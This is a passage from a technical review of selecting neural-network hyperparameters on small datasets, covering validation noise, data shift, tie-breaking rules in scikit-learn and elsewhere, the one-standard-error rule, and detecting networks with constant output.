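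Redrawing the holdout split for each configuration reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% when the searches used the area under the ROC curve, and reduced test regret by 0.6 points. Across all metrics and resampling schemes, however, it made overtuning slightly more common. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation with HEBO, one of the two programs tested, made overtuning slightly more frequent but about a quarter smaller, and lowered test regret by 0.2 points.

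Trying to prevent misleading selection by setting aside extra examples just for the final choice can make the chosen models worse, because fewer examples remain for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who found this when tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets.

Some other studies found little harm from selection. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports that validation and test regret fell together as the hyperparameter searches continued, with only small gaps between them. Both levelled off at the same time, which suggests that the limited search space had no better configurations left.

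Fregonara and colleagues compared the network with the best validation score to the one with the best test score in the same pool of 30 networks. In many cases these were the same network. Where they differed, the gain from choosing on the test set was usually small compared with the variation between data splits. This gain can never be negative, and it overstates the real loss from choosing on the validation set, because the best test score is partly luck. Their feed-forward networks had 4,000 examples available, so the results are reassuring about moderately small datasets, but less so about a dataset of 100.

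### Random choice, validation and the best in the pool

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested how much selection helps in their pools of 48 feed-forward networks. They trained every network for 100 epochs without early stopping, so the validation scores did not influence training. They compared the network with the lowest validation error to the average network in the pool, which is the expected result of choosing at random, and to the network with the lowest test error.

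They repeated this 20 or 30 times for each task, each time with 48 new configurations, new initial weights and new batch orders. They also redrew the data split, except on the two protein tasks, whose benchmark fixes it. The molecular tasks were to predict how easily a compound passes through a layer of intestinal cells (Caco2) and how readily it dissolves in fat (lipophilicity). In the scaffold splits, the test compounds have core structures that don't occur in the training data. In the mismatch split, the test compounds also have new core structures, but the validation compounds don't.

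The table gives the median squared error on the test set, after they had removed networks that were constant or had mostly inactive units:

| Task | Random choice | Lowest validation error | Best in the pool | Times validation found the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caco2, random split | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.335 | 0 of 20 |
| Caco2, scaffold split | 0.519 | 0.475 | 0.445 | 2 of 20 |
| Lipophilicity, random split | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.396 | 7 of 30 |
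| Lipophilicity, scaffold split | 0.546 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 10 of 30 |
| Lipophilicity, mismatch split | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 | 1 of 20 |
| Amylase (protein) | 2.514 | 2.577 | 1.468 | 1 of 20 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein) | 23.05 | 22.92 | 20.58 | 0 of 30 |
| Response to new drugs | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 | 1 of 20 |

Selection on validation error found the best network in only 22 of 190 pools, compared with about six expected from random choice. But when it missed the best network, the one it selected was often only slightly worse. On the three lipophilicity tasks, the selected network beat the pool average in 78 of 80 repetitions and closed about two-thirds of the gap between a random choice and the best. On the two Caco2 tasks, it beat the average in 29 of 40.

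On the two protein tasks and the drug-response task, it did so in only 38 of 70, barely better than chance. Those pools contained better networks than the ones selected. On Amylase, the best network's error was little more than half that of the selected one.

The rank correlation between validation and test error shows the same division. It is 1 if both errors put the networks in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On the molecular tasks it ranged from 0.44 to 0.77, compared with 0.19 for drug response, 0.01 for Amylase and −0.10 for Hydrophobic Core. A correlation of 0.44 was evidently enough for selection to help, though not enough to find the best network reliably.

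### Noise in the validation scores and shifts in the data

Selection can fail because the validation scores are noisy, or because the validation examples differ from those the network will be used on. Let V(λ) be configuration λ's error on an unlimited supply of examples like the validation set, and T(λ) its error on examples like the test set. The measured validation error is V(λ) + e, where e is noise. More examples, splits and seeds make e smaller, but they don't reduce the difference between V and T.

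A large difference between validation and test performance does not affect selection if it is the same for every configuration, because the ranking stays the same. Nagarsekar and colleagues showed this with the drug-response data by moving examples that all the networks found difficult into the test set and easier ones into the validation set. The rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and to 0.71 in another, although they had expected the change to ruin the selection. The networks mostly did badly on the same examples, so their test performance fell together. The construction is circular because it uses the networks' own errors, but it shows that harder test data need not change which network is best.

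The mismatch split for lipophilicity supports the same conclusion. The rank correlation was still 0.72, even though the test compounds were structurally new and the validation compounds were not.

On Hydrophobic Core, where every test variant was fitter than any variant in the training data, the shift did change the order of the configurations. The best networks were wider than the selected ones and also had about twice the learning rate, less dropout and less weight decay. A shortage of validation examples is an unlikely explanation, because this dataset has 24,935 variants. Extending the search from eight configurations to 48 lowered the test error on tasks where the validation order carried over to the test set, but not on Hydrophobic Core.

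Choosing the network with the fewest weights gave a median error of 22.08 on this task, lower than the 22.92 from choosing on validation error. The best networks were wide, however, so this result is not evidence that small networks extrapolate better. When several networks tied for the fewest weights, the rule took the first one drawn, so its learning rate, dropout and weight decay were effectively random, and they happened to be closer to the best values than those chosen by validation error. A single selected network can therefore do well for reasons unrelated to its width.

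*Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (Grewe and Frochte, 2026) provides a clear case of noise in predicting how deeply a jet of water and abrasive cuts into a nickel alloy. Of 130 usable measurements, 15 were set aside for testing. A gradient-boosting model had the lowest error on those 15, at 0.262 mm. In ten-fold cross-validation on other measurements, its error was 0.520 mm and it ranked seventh. The errors in the ten folds had a standard deviation of 0.220 mm, so the original result was only about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average fold. Chance often produces a difference of that size, and the model that ranks first on 15 measurements is likely to have benefited from it.

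They also tried 60 configurations for each of several models, with about 16 validation points in each inner fold. Tuning reduced the error of gradient boosting from 0.524 mm to 0.431 mm, but it raised the error of a model that combined a physical formula with a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical interpolator, from 0.432 mm to 0.504 mm. The gradient-boosting defaults left enough room for improvement that tuning helped despite the noise in scores from only 16 points. The hybrid's defaults were already good, and tuning on so few points replaced them with worse settings. The study included little work on neural networks, but noisy validation scores affect them in the same way.

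Noise and shift can also occur together. Dirks and Poole (2022), in *Automatic Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization for Extrapolation*, tuned networks that predict the dry matter in mangoes from the light they reflect. Their training and validation data came from harvests up to 2017 and their test data from 2018. Even with more than 3,000 validation examples, the scores were noisy because retraining the same configuration from different initial weights gave different errors. They reduced the noise by training several networks per configuration and averaging their predictions. To deal with the shift, they validated on the latest third of the pre-2018 samples instead of a random third. With both changes, an automatic search of about 2,000 configurations found a network that performed about as well as the best published one, which experts had tuned partly by hand.

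Someone with only a small dataset can check whether noise or data shift is the larger problem by randomly splitting the validation examples into two halves and ranking the configurations on each half. If the two rankings disagree, the scores are too noisy to support a choice. If they agree but differ from the ranking on newer or otherwise different data, the difference is due to a shift in the data. With 20 examples, the two rankings will nearly always disagree, and repeated cross-validation is then more useful than further diagnosis.

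### When width and depth hardly matter

The choice of architecture sometimes makes so little difference that a wrong choice is harmless. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, predicted which children in Bangladesh would die before the age of five. They trained networks with one hidden layer on surveys from 2011 and 2014 and tested them on the 2022 survey. The area under the ROC curve was as follows:

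| Units in the hidden layer | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.732 |
| 16 | 0.734 |
| 32 | 0.734 |
| 64 | 0.732 |
| 128 | 0.730 |

The validation scheme seemed to matter far more than the network's width. The 32-unit network scored 0.775 with all the surveys mixed and split at random, 0.730 when tested on the later survey, and 0.669 when trained and tested on only the 2022 survey. The same design scored 0.734 in the comparison of widths, and the difference between 0.734 and 0.730 is as large as the whole effect of width.

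With 33,962 births, the dataset was not small in the usual sense, but only 1,290 of the children had died, and the precision of the area under the curve depends heavily on the number of deaths. The 2022-only test set contained 71 deaths. A standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.036 for its score, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.74 and includes the 0.730 from the later-survey scheme.

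When Fahim and colleagues compared the later-survey and 2022-only schemes on the 2,308 test children common to both, the difference shrank from 0.060 to 0.011, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.065. Most of the apparent effect of the validation scheme therefore came from which children were in the test set, and the networks themselves were about equally good.

Width may have mattered so little because the task was simple. Logistic regression did about as well, and so did a network with a linear activation function, which can only represent a linear model. These results don't justify expecting width to matter as little on a task where nonlinear models clearly do better.

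Several widths also did equally well in *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026), which used data simulated from a known equation. As the network describing the system's state grew wider, the validation loss and the error in the recovered equation both levelled off. The study shows the range of results over three splits, so readers can compare the effect of width with the variation between splits.

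Without such a range, small differences are easy to overinterpret. *ArrowFlow* (2026) gives test errors by width and depth for a network that works with rankings of its inputs instead of weighted sums. On Iris, a classic dataset of 150 flowers, the error was 6.0% with one layer of 128 units and 2.7% with two layers of 64 and 128. On Wine, a dataset of similar size, the same change raised the error from 3.3% to 6.1%. The paper concludes that depth helps on Iris and hurts on Wine. But if each flower counts once, the improvement on Iris is a drop from nine mistakes to four, and the 6.0% error has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Depth may have had these effects, but the scores could also differ this much by chance.

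The strongest evidence that good architectures stay good on small datasets comes from Bornschein and colleagues, who found no clear changes in the ranking of architectures as they shrank the training set. They propose that an architecture that does better than another on average at one training-set size will do better at every other size, if the data come from the same source. The proposal assumes that both networks have a well-tuned learning rate and are large enough that doubling their number of weights brings no noticeable improvement. They know of no theoretical argument for the proposal.

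Their hypothesis concerns averages, so a single comparison can still favour the worse architecture. They measure the reliability of a single comparison by dividing the average difference in loss between two architectures by the standard deviation of that difference. If this ratio is 1 and the differences are roughly normal, one comparison in six will favour the worse architecture. If it is 0.5, nearly one in three will. On the smallest training sets the differences shrink, because the architectures all learn little more than to give every class the same probability.

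Their results still suggest a way to tune fewer hyperparameters on a small validation set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with three hidden layers came close to their best performance with between 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer, whatever the size of the training set. Someone who only wants a good network can therefore choose a large width in advance, or reuse one that worked on a larger dataset of the same kind, and use the few validation examples to tune the learning rate and weight decay. Making a claim about width still requires varying it, with enough splits and seeds to tell its effect from the noise.

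## Ties in the validation score and the rules that break them

On a small validation set, several configurations often share the highest score. These configurations form the tie set, and something other than the score must determine which of them becomes the validation-selected network. Often the choice depends only on the order in which someone listed the hyperparameter values.

### How often scores tie

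With 20 validation examples, accuracy can take only 21 values, and networks that are right about 80% of the time mostly land on five or six of them. Whether two networks tie depends on the examples where exactly one of them is right. Suppose that there are d such examples and that the networks are equally good, so each of these examples is equally likely to favour either one. The d examples can then fall in 2^d equally likely ways. The scores are equal when half of the examples favour each network, which happens in C(d, d/2) of these ways. For even d,

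P(tie) = C(d, d/2)/2^d.

The probability of a tie is 50% for d = 2, 37.5% for d = 4 and 24.6% for d = 10. For large even d, it is close to √(2/(πd)), or about 8% for d = 100. A tie is impossible when d is odd and certain when d = 0.

Networks trained on the same data mostly make the same mistakes, which keeps d small. If two networks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 6.4 of 20 examples on average and tie 16% of the time. If they disagree on only two examples on average, they tie 30% of the time.

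Ties for first place are even more common when there are many candidates. Suppose 50 networks, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are scored on 20 validation examples. If their errors are independent, at least two networks share the top score in 59% of searches. If they all get the same 14 examples right and the same two wrong, and guess on the other four, the share of searches with a tie rises to 87%, and an average of 3.7 networks have the top score. Networks that have collapsed to predicting the more common class for every input always tie with one another.

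Ties can be frequent even with very few candidates. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three classifiers on 64 datasets, some with no more than 60 training examples. They used a quarter of the training examples for validation. Although the classifiers were of quite different kinds, the best validation score was tied in 20.1% of selections when the validation series had isolated missing points and in 13.4% when they had one continuous gap.

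### What each rule favours

| Rule | What it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Values that someone wrote first | Often means the smallest values |
| Last in the list | Values that someone wrote last | Often means the largest values |
| Fewest weights | Small networks | Biases any comparison of network sizes |
| Earliest epoch | Briefly trained networks | May keep a network that needed more training |
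| Closest to the centre of the search space | Moderate values | Depends on the ranges chosen |
| Random draw | No particular configuration | Adds noise to the result |
| Second metric, such as log loss | Networks that are rarely confident and wrong | The second metric is noisy too |
| Averaging the tied networks' predictions | No particular configuration | Leaves several networks to run and describe |

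When ties go to the network with the fewest weights, the number of inputs can determine which network counts as simpler. With 2,048 inputs, a network with four hidden layers of 64 units has about 144,000 weights and biases, and one with a single layer of 128 units has about 262,000, so the rule picks the deeper network. With ten inputs, it picks the shallower one, which has about 1,500 compared with about 13,000 for the deeper one. The rule can also leave a tie unresolved, as it did for Nagarsekar and colleagues. A complete rule needs a last step that always decides, such as choosing the lowest configuration number.

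Averaging over the tie set can mean averaging the networks' predictions or their test scores. Averaging predictions produces a combined model, which may be more accurate than its members but doesn't show which width or depth is best. Averaging test scores gives the expected score of a network picked at random from the tie set, without the noise of picking just one. This is the better option when the claim is about the tuning procedure, because no particular network has to be deployed.

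### How list order becomes a preference for small networks

Most people list grid values in ascending order, so choosing the first listed value in a tie usually means choosing the smallest. Suppose someone trains one network at each of four widths, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and all four are equally good. As before, each network gets 14 of the 20 validation examples right and two wrong, and guesses on the other four. If ties go to the first in the list, the search selects width 64 in 40% of cases, 128 in 27%, 256 in 19% and 512 in 14%. Listing the widths in descending order reverses these percentages. Someone who ran the ascending search on many such datasets would see narrower networks win more often, even though all four widths were equally good.

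In the June 2026 version of *sklearn/model_selection/_search.py*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the grid search gives configurations with equal mean scores the same rank and returns the first one with the best rank. A comment in scikit-learn's *Test the search module* describes the intended result as selecting "the smallest parameter in case of ties". The search does this for the test's grid, which lists the values 1, 2 and 3, but it would select the largest if the values were in descending order.

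With several hyperparameters, the code sorts their names alphabetically, keeps the values of each in the order written, and changes the value of the last hyperparameter fastest. If the names are `depth`, `learning_rate` and `width`, the tied combination with the earliest-listed depth wins. If several share that depth, the earliest-listed learning rate decides, then the earliest-listed width.

Renaming a hyperparameter can therefore change the winner. Suppose that a network with one layer and a learning rate of 0.001 ties with a network with four layers and a learning rate of 0.0001, and that the values of both hyperparameters are listed in ascending order. The one-layer network wins because the depth comes before the learning rate alphabetically. If the user had named the depth `n_layers`, the learning rate would come first, and the four-layer network would win.

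Random search in scikit-learn breaks ties with the same code, but this does less harm there. If at least one hyperparameter has a continuous distribution, the library draws each configuration independently, so taking the first of the tied configurations is equivalent to picking one at random. Someone who generates a balanced design and lists it by depth and width can get the same effect by shuffling the list before the search.

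The library also treats scores as tied only if they are exactly equal. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1. Two networks with the same three error rates, but on different folds, can therefore get different averages, and the choice between them then depends on rounding error. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by treating scores within 10⁻¹² of the best as tied.

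If scoring fails for every configuration, they all tie for first place, and the search returns the first one in the list with only a warning.

According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.GridSearchCV*, users can replace the default by passing `refit` a function that receives all the results and returns the index of the chosen configuration. A tie rule takes a few lines of code in this function, and publishing the function documents the rule exactly.

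### Earliest or latest

Checkpoints are considered in the order of training, so a program that saves one only when the validation score strictly improves will keep the earliest of several tied epochs. A program that also saves when the score is equal will keep the latest. Giving the program the same score for several epochs in a row is a quick way to find out which it does.

Ties also affect early stopping, which usually ends training after a set number of epochs without improvement, called the patience. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines improvement so that an equal score does not count. With 20 validation examples, accuracy then has to rise by at least five percentage points to count. Training can therefore stop while a network is still improving steadily, if it improves too slowly to get one more example right within the patience.

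Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, measured what happens to test accuracy when ties go to the latest candidate instead of the earliest. Their candidates were not neural networks but harnesses, programs around a fixed language model that decide what it stores, retrieves and sees. Another language model wrote 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, using the results of earlier rounds. The task was to classify texts from three datasets on chemical reactions, disease symptoms and criminal charges. Two simpler methods, used for comparison, scored each harness on a small subset of the validation examples, which either stayed the same throughout or changed every round:

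| Validation examples per dataset | Subset | Harnesses sharing the top score | Test accuracy, earliest | Test accuracy, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Fixed | 13 to 16 | 45.2% | 41.8% |
| 2 or 3 | Redrawn | 2 to 5 | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| 6 or 10 | Fixed | 4 to 12 | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| 6 or 10 | Redrawn | 1 or 2 | 48.2% | 47.9% |

With the smallest fixed subset, about a quarter of the harnesses tied, and the choice of tie rule changed test accuracy by 3.4 points. Each accuracy is an average of only three runs, and the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, assuming the two averages are independent. With 6 or 10 examples per dataset, the difference almost disappeared, even though up to 12 harnesses still tied. The tie rule therefore doesn't always matter when many harnesses tie.

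Miyai and colleagues point out that reusing a fixed subset encourages changes that work only on those examples. Later harnesses had more opportunity to pick up such changes, which may be why the latest one didn't do better even though its author had seen more results. The same could be true of later epochs in a training run or later configurations in an adaptive search, but not of a random search over networks, where earlier results don't influence later configurations.

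The methods ranked in the same order under both rules. Miyai and colleagues' method, which estimates a score for the full validation set, never produced a tie and reached 47.6% with the smaller subsets and 49.3% with the larger ones. For their main results, they used the earliest-candidate rule, which was more favourable to the competing methods. Choosing the rule that favours the competing methods is sensible whenever one method ties more often than another.

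### Random draws that others can repeat

A random draw avoids favouring small or early networks, but someone who doesn't like the result can draw again. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by making the draw reproducible. They sorted the tied classifiers by name and drew one with a seed computed from the dataset, the experiment's own seed, the proportion of missing values, their pattern in the validation data and the method of filling them in. The test data didn't influence the draw. Sorting makes the draw independent of the order in which the program stores the candidates, and the computed seed makes it independent of the order in which the experiments run. A function in scikit-activeml's *Source code for skactiveml.utils._selection* makes a similar seeded draw among tied minimum values.

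They also recorded the size of every tie set and repeated their analysis without the comparisons that involved a tie. Their main finding was that classifiers chosen on validation data with the wrong pattern of missing values lost 1.14 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class). Without ties, the loss was 1.23 points, so the random draws had not created the effect. This check is limited because leaving out ties also changes which datasets count most, and two of the 64 dropped out.

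Another check is to apply a different tie rule to the stored scores, which requires no new selection runs. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, in effect did this when choosing among 64 configurations for each of 14 image-classification tasks. In the main experiment, ties went to the configuration closest to the centre of the search space, then to the one with the lower number. A later analysis of the same tasks replaced distance from the centre with other criteria, again ending with the lower number. Both rules selected the same configuration for all 14 tasks. The paper mentions the difference in rules, so readers know that it didn't affect the choices. If the paper had described only one rule, someone reproducing the other analysis might have got different networks without knowing why.

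### Near-ties and the one-standard-error rule

Averaging over many runs makes exact ties rare. In a plan with ten splits of 100 examples and five seeds, each configuration's accuracy is an average over 1,000 predictions and moves in steps of 0.1 points. But the predictions cover only 100 different examples, so a lead of 0.1 points is well within the noise and doesn't show which configuration is better.

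With two or three validation examples per dataset, the scores estimated by Miyai and colleagues' method never tied for first place. But when they scored all 60 harnesses from one run on the full validation set, the rank correlation between those scores and the estimates was only 0.13. With 6 or 10 examples per dataset, it was 0.62. Grid search output has the same weakness, and scikit-learn's *plot grid search stats* warns users that this output does not show how certain the differences between models are.

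The one-standard-error rule, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984 for choosing the size of decision trees, deals with near-ties by treating similar scores as equal. In cross-validation with k folds, it works as follows:

1. Find the configuration with the best average score.
2. Divide the standard deviation of its k fold scores by √k to get the standard error.
3. Keep every configuration whose average is within one standard error of the best.
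4. Choose the simplest of these.

Suppose the best configuration averages 84% over five folds, with a standard deviation of nine points across folds. The standard error is 9/√5 = 4.0 points, so the one-standard-error rule selects the simplest configuration that averages at least 80%.

Software examples often use a similar rule with a wider margin. scikit-learn's *plot grid search refit callable* selects the model with the fewest components among those within one standard deviation of the best score, rather than one standard error. In the example above, this would lower the threshold from 80% to 75%. scikit-learn's *plot grid search digits* first removes models with a precision of 0.98 or less. Of the rest, it keeps those within one standard deviation of the best recall (the share of positive cases found) and picks the fastest. Speed is a good criterion for someone who has to run the model,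 and choosing by speed, unlike preferring small networks, doesn't imply that the chosen model generalises better.

The one-standard-error rule has two problems on small datasets. The standard error is only approximate because the fold scores are not independent. It also measures the uncertainty of only one configuration's score, so it is better to calculate the difference between two configurations' scores in each fold and use the standard error of the average difference.

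The rule can admit mediocre configurations, and because the best score is inflated, it can also exclude good ones. In the earlier calculation with 50 configurations of varying quality and 20 validation examples, the top score averages about 96%, while the truly best configuration averages about 87%. The estimated standard error at 96% is 4.5 points, so the threshold is about 91%, and the truly best configuration will usually score below it.

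It is also unclear whether smaller networks should be preferred. A smaller decision tree is easier to read and often generalises better, but the same isn't generally true of a smaller neural network. Bornschein and colleagues, for example, found that wide networks did well even on small training sets. For neural networks, the rule is most useful for deciding which configurations count as tied. Speed, a second metric or a random draw can then break the tie.

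### Selecting by accuracy or by loss

Networks rarely tie on log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Two networks that each get 16 of 20 examples right will almost certainly have different log losses. One might therefore avoid ties by selecting by log loss from the start.

However, one example can dominate log loss. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, that example adds 6.9/20 = 0.35 to the average over 20 examples. At a probability of 0.1, it would add only 0.12. One mislabelled example can therefore make a network that is nearly always right score worse than a less confident one that makes more mistakes.

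Apicella and colleagues compared the two approaches for choosing an epoch. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, with several training losses, and chose an epoch either by a validation loss or by the metric they ultimately cared about. They then calculated how far the chosen epoch's test score fell below the best test score of any epoch, as a percentage of that best score. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall for networks trained with cross-entropy, which is another name for log loss. Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient are measures of classification quality that are less forgiving than accuracy when a network neglects rare classes:

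| Metric that matters | Full run, chosen by log loss | Full run, chosen by the metric | Early stopping by log loss | Early stopping by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Matthews correlation | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |

Choosing by the metric itself worked better than choosing by log loss when training ran to the end, but log loss worked better when the same measure also decided when to stop, with a patience of 20 epochs. Ties could explain the reversal, because a metric that changes in steps can stay level for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling. The study doesn't test this explanation separately.

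Other results suggest that log loss does badly because it puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Apicella and colleagues also used C-Loss, which limits the penalty for each example. For image classifiers trained with cross-entropy for the full run, the 95th percentile of the shortfall in accuracy was 18.3% when they chose the epoch by log loss, 1.8% by accuracy and 1.6% by C-Loss. But no measure was best in every setting. On the tabular datasets, with the same training loss and a full run, C-Loss had the largest shortfall in accuracy of the four criteria, at 19.3%.

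These figures may not apply to a dataset of 100 examples, because the study left out datasets with fewer than 1,000, and even its smallest validation sets had about 135. With a validation set of 20, accuracy is coarser and ties are more frequent, but the average loss is also noisier, and it is hard to say whether accuracy or loss becomes less reliable. The study also compared epochs within a run, whereas a hyperparameter search compares configurations, whose confidence may differ much more.

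If accuracy is what matters, a reasonable compromise is to select by accuracy and use a loss only to break ties. A confident mistake then affects the choice only between networks with equal accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, may be a safer tie-breaker than log loss because its penalty for a confident mistake is limited. If training has to stop early, the loss is the better signal for when to stop, and accuracy can still be used to choose among the completed epochs.

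### What to report about a tie

A report should state the full tie rule, including any tolerance and the final step that guarantees a single selection. It should also give the number of configurations in the tie set and the range of their test scores, which shows how much the headline result could have changed under a different tie rule. Researchers should calculate this range only after applying the rule, because choosing among the tied networks by test score would turn the test set into a second validation set.

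Part of the range is noise in the test scores. If four networks each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, their highest and lowest scores on 50 test examples would differ by about 12 points. Shared mistakes reduce this gap, but a wide range still doesn't prove that the tied networks differ in quality.

Sometimes the choice among similar settings makes little difference. Moore (2021), in *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates*, tuned two hyperparameters of a statistical model that finds the ends of sentences. Tuning on 1,000 annotated sentences instead of more than 35,000 gave slightly better results on test text of the same kind and only slightly worse results on a different kind. When tuning affects test scores this little, their range within a tie set will probably be narrow, and reporting it will reassure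 readers.

A few sentences are enough to report a tie and the rule that broke it. For a search over 48 configurations, they might be: "Seven configurations shared the best validation accuracy, 17 out of 20. We chose the one with the lowest Brier score, and its test accuracy was 78%. Test accuracy across the seven ranged from 70% to 82%."

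## Detecting and counting networks with constant or nearly constant output

If 80% of the examples belong to one class, a network can reach 80% accuracy by always predicting that class. A network that gives the same output for every input is a constant model, or flat model (the term is unrelated to flat minima of the training loss). A degenerate model is one that, by a stated criterion, is constant, is nearly constant, or has lost most of its working units. Such networks are easy to miss on small datasets because their scores look like those of weak but working networks.

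### How a network comes to ignore its input

A ReLU unit is dead if its weighted sum is negative, and its output therefore zero, for every training example. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't update them. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), ordinary training cannot switch such a unit back on. This is strictly true only while the unit's inputs stay the same, as they do when the earlier layers are frozen. If those layers are still training, their outputs can change enough to revive the unit.

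When every unit in a layer is dead, no information about the input gets past that layer. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) prove in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* that training can then adjust only the later weights and biases, so the network settles on the best constant output. This is the mean of the targets for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the share of each class in the training data for log loss. They also saw partial collapse, in which a network fitted the target for some inputs and gave an average for the rest.

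Units with an S-shaped activation function such as tanh have a similar problem called saturation. At a weighted sum of 5, tanh is within 0.0001 of its maximum and its slope is 0.00018, so the output barely responds to the input and the gradient almost vanishes. Unscaled inputs, such as incomes in dollars, can push most units into this range.

The differences between inputs can also fade without any unit dying. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance*, follow the angle between the lists of numbers that two inputs produce in each layer. In very wide ReLU layers with random initial weights, an angle θ becomes θ′ in the next layer, where

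cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Two inputs that start at right angles are 47° apart after four layers and 29° apart after ten. The angle θ between them shrinks faster in narrow layers. Under a small-angle approximation, 50 layers of 50 units reduce sin²θ about 43 times as much as 50 very wide layers would.

Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets. On MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, networks with 40 layers of 50 units averaged 52% accuracy and those with 50 layers averaged 24%. Guessing gives about 10%. Training lasted only one epoch, so some of these networks may have been learning slowly rather than stuck. This effect is minor with the one to four hidden layers that most people use on small datasets.

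Heavy weight decay can make a constant output the best solution. For example, suppose a network predicts a·b·x, with one weight in each of two layers, and the inputs and targets are standardised with a positive correlation c. Training minimises half the mean squared error plus (λ/2)(a² + b²), where λ is the weight decay. Because a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, the best value of ab is c − λ if λ is smaller than c, and zero otherwise. If the correlation is 0.1, any weight decay of 0.1 or more makes the best output constant. With a single layer, weight decay would only shrink the coefficient of x, to c/(1 + λ). With three or more layers, setting all the weights to zero is a local minimum for any positive weight decay.

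Networks whose output starts out nearly constant also stay that way if they are trained too little. With 80 training examples in batches of 16, an epoch has only five updates, so 20 epochs make 100. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, no weight moves much further than 0.01 over those 100 updates.

Class imbalance lowers the loss a network can reach with constant output. Predicting the class shares for every input gives a log loss of 0.69 when two classes are equally common, but 0.33 when one of them makes up 90% of the data, which leaves less room to reduce the loss by using the input.

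Even with ten equally common classes, 90% of the examples are negative examples for each output unit. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) describes networks that also had ReLU in the output layer. A third of their output units became permanently inactive, and accuracy averaged 47%. Ordinary classifiers avoid this particular failure because they have no ReLU on the output.

### The chance that an untrained network blocks an input

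One can calculate how often random initial weights in a ReLU network block an input completely if every layer has w units, the weights are drawn independently from distributions symmetric around zero, and the biases are zero.

1. For a given nonzero input, a unit's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so the unit outputs zero with probability 1/2.
2. All w units in a layer output zero with probability 2^(−w).
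3. If at least one unit is active, the next layer receives a nonzero input and the same argument applies. The input gets through L layers with probability (1 − 2^(−w))^L.
4. The probability that some layer blocks it is therefore 1 − (1 − 2^(−w))^L.

| Width (w) | Blocked in 4 ReLU layers | Blocked in 10 ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 94% |
| 4 | 23% | 48% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 64 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

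L counts only the layers with ReLU, which usually excludes the output layer. The formula applies to a single input, but a network is constant only if it blocks every input, so Lu and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on the chance of total collapse.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) adds the opposite bound on the chance of total collapse. For ten layers of width 2 with zero biases, that chance is between 44% and 94%. The paper also shows that the true chance approaches the value given by the single-input formula as networks get deeper. By that formula, a ten-layer network needs a width of about 10 to keep the chance below 1%.

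Lu and colleagues checked this by fitting the function |x| with networks that had nine ReLU layers of width 2 and a linear output. About 90% collapsed with each optimiser and common initialisation scheme they used, close to the 92% from the formula. A single hidden layer of two units can represent |x| exactly, so these networks had enough capacity and the failure came from training.

At width 64, the narrowest that Nagarsekar and colleagues used, an untrained network almost never blocks an input. If such a network has constant output after training, it became constant during training, for example because a large update pushed many weighted sums below zero at once.

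Individual units die much more often than whole layers. In *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks*, Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016) trained networks with 20 layers of 64 units for five steps on 1,000 points of random noise. On average, 5% of the units in layer 3, 20% in layer 10 and 30% in layer 20 output zero for every point, which still left about 45 working units in layer 20. The angle θ between two inputs to a layer shrinks with depth, which helps to explain the increase. A random unit outputs zero for both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), which is 25% when they are at right angles and close to 50% when they are nearly parallel.

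Nagarsekar and colleagues attribute the many inactive units in their study to the lack of normalisation layers. Batch normalisation recentres each unit's weighted sums over a batch, so they are unlikely to all be negative. Lu and colleagues found that batch normalisation let narrow networks escape collapse, while dropout and weight normalisation did not.

### Tests that need no test set

Every test below can use the training examples, with dropout switched off, so nobody has to open the test set to find degenerate models:

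| Test | What to compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spread | Standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets | Needs a cut-off |
| Classes predicted | Number of different classes the network ever predicts | A good network may never predict a rare class |
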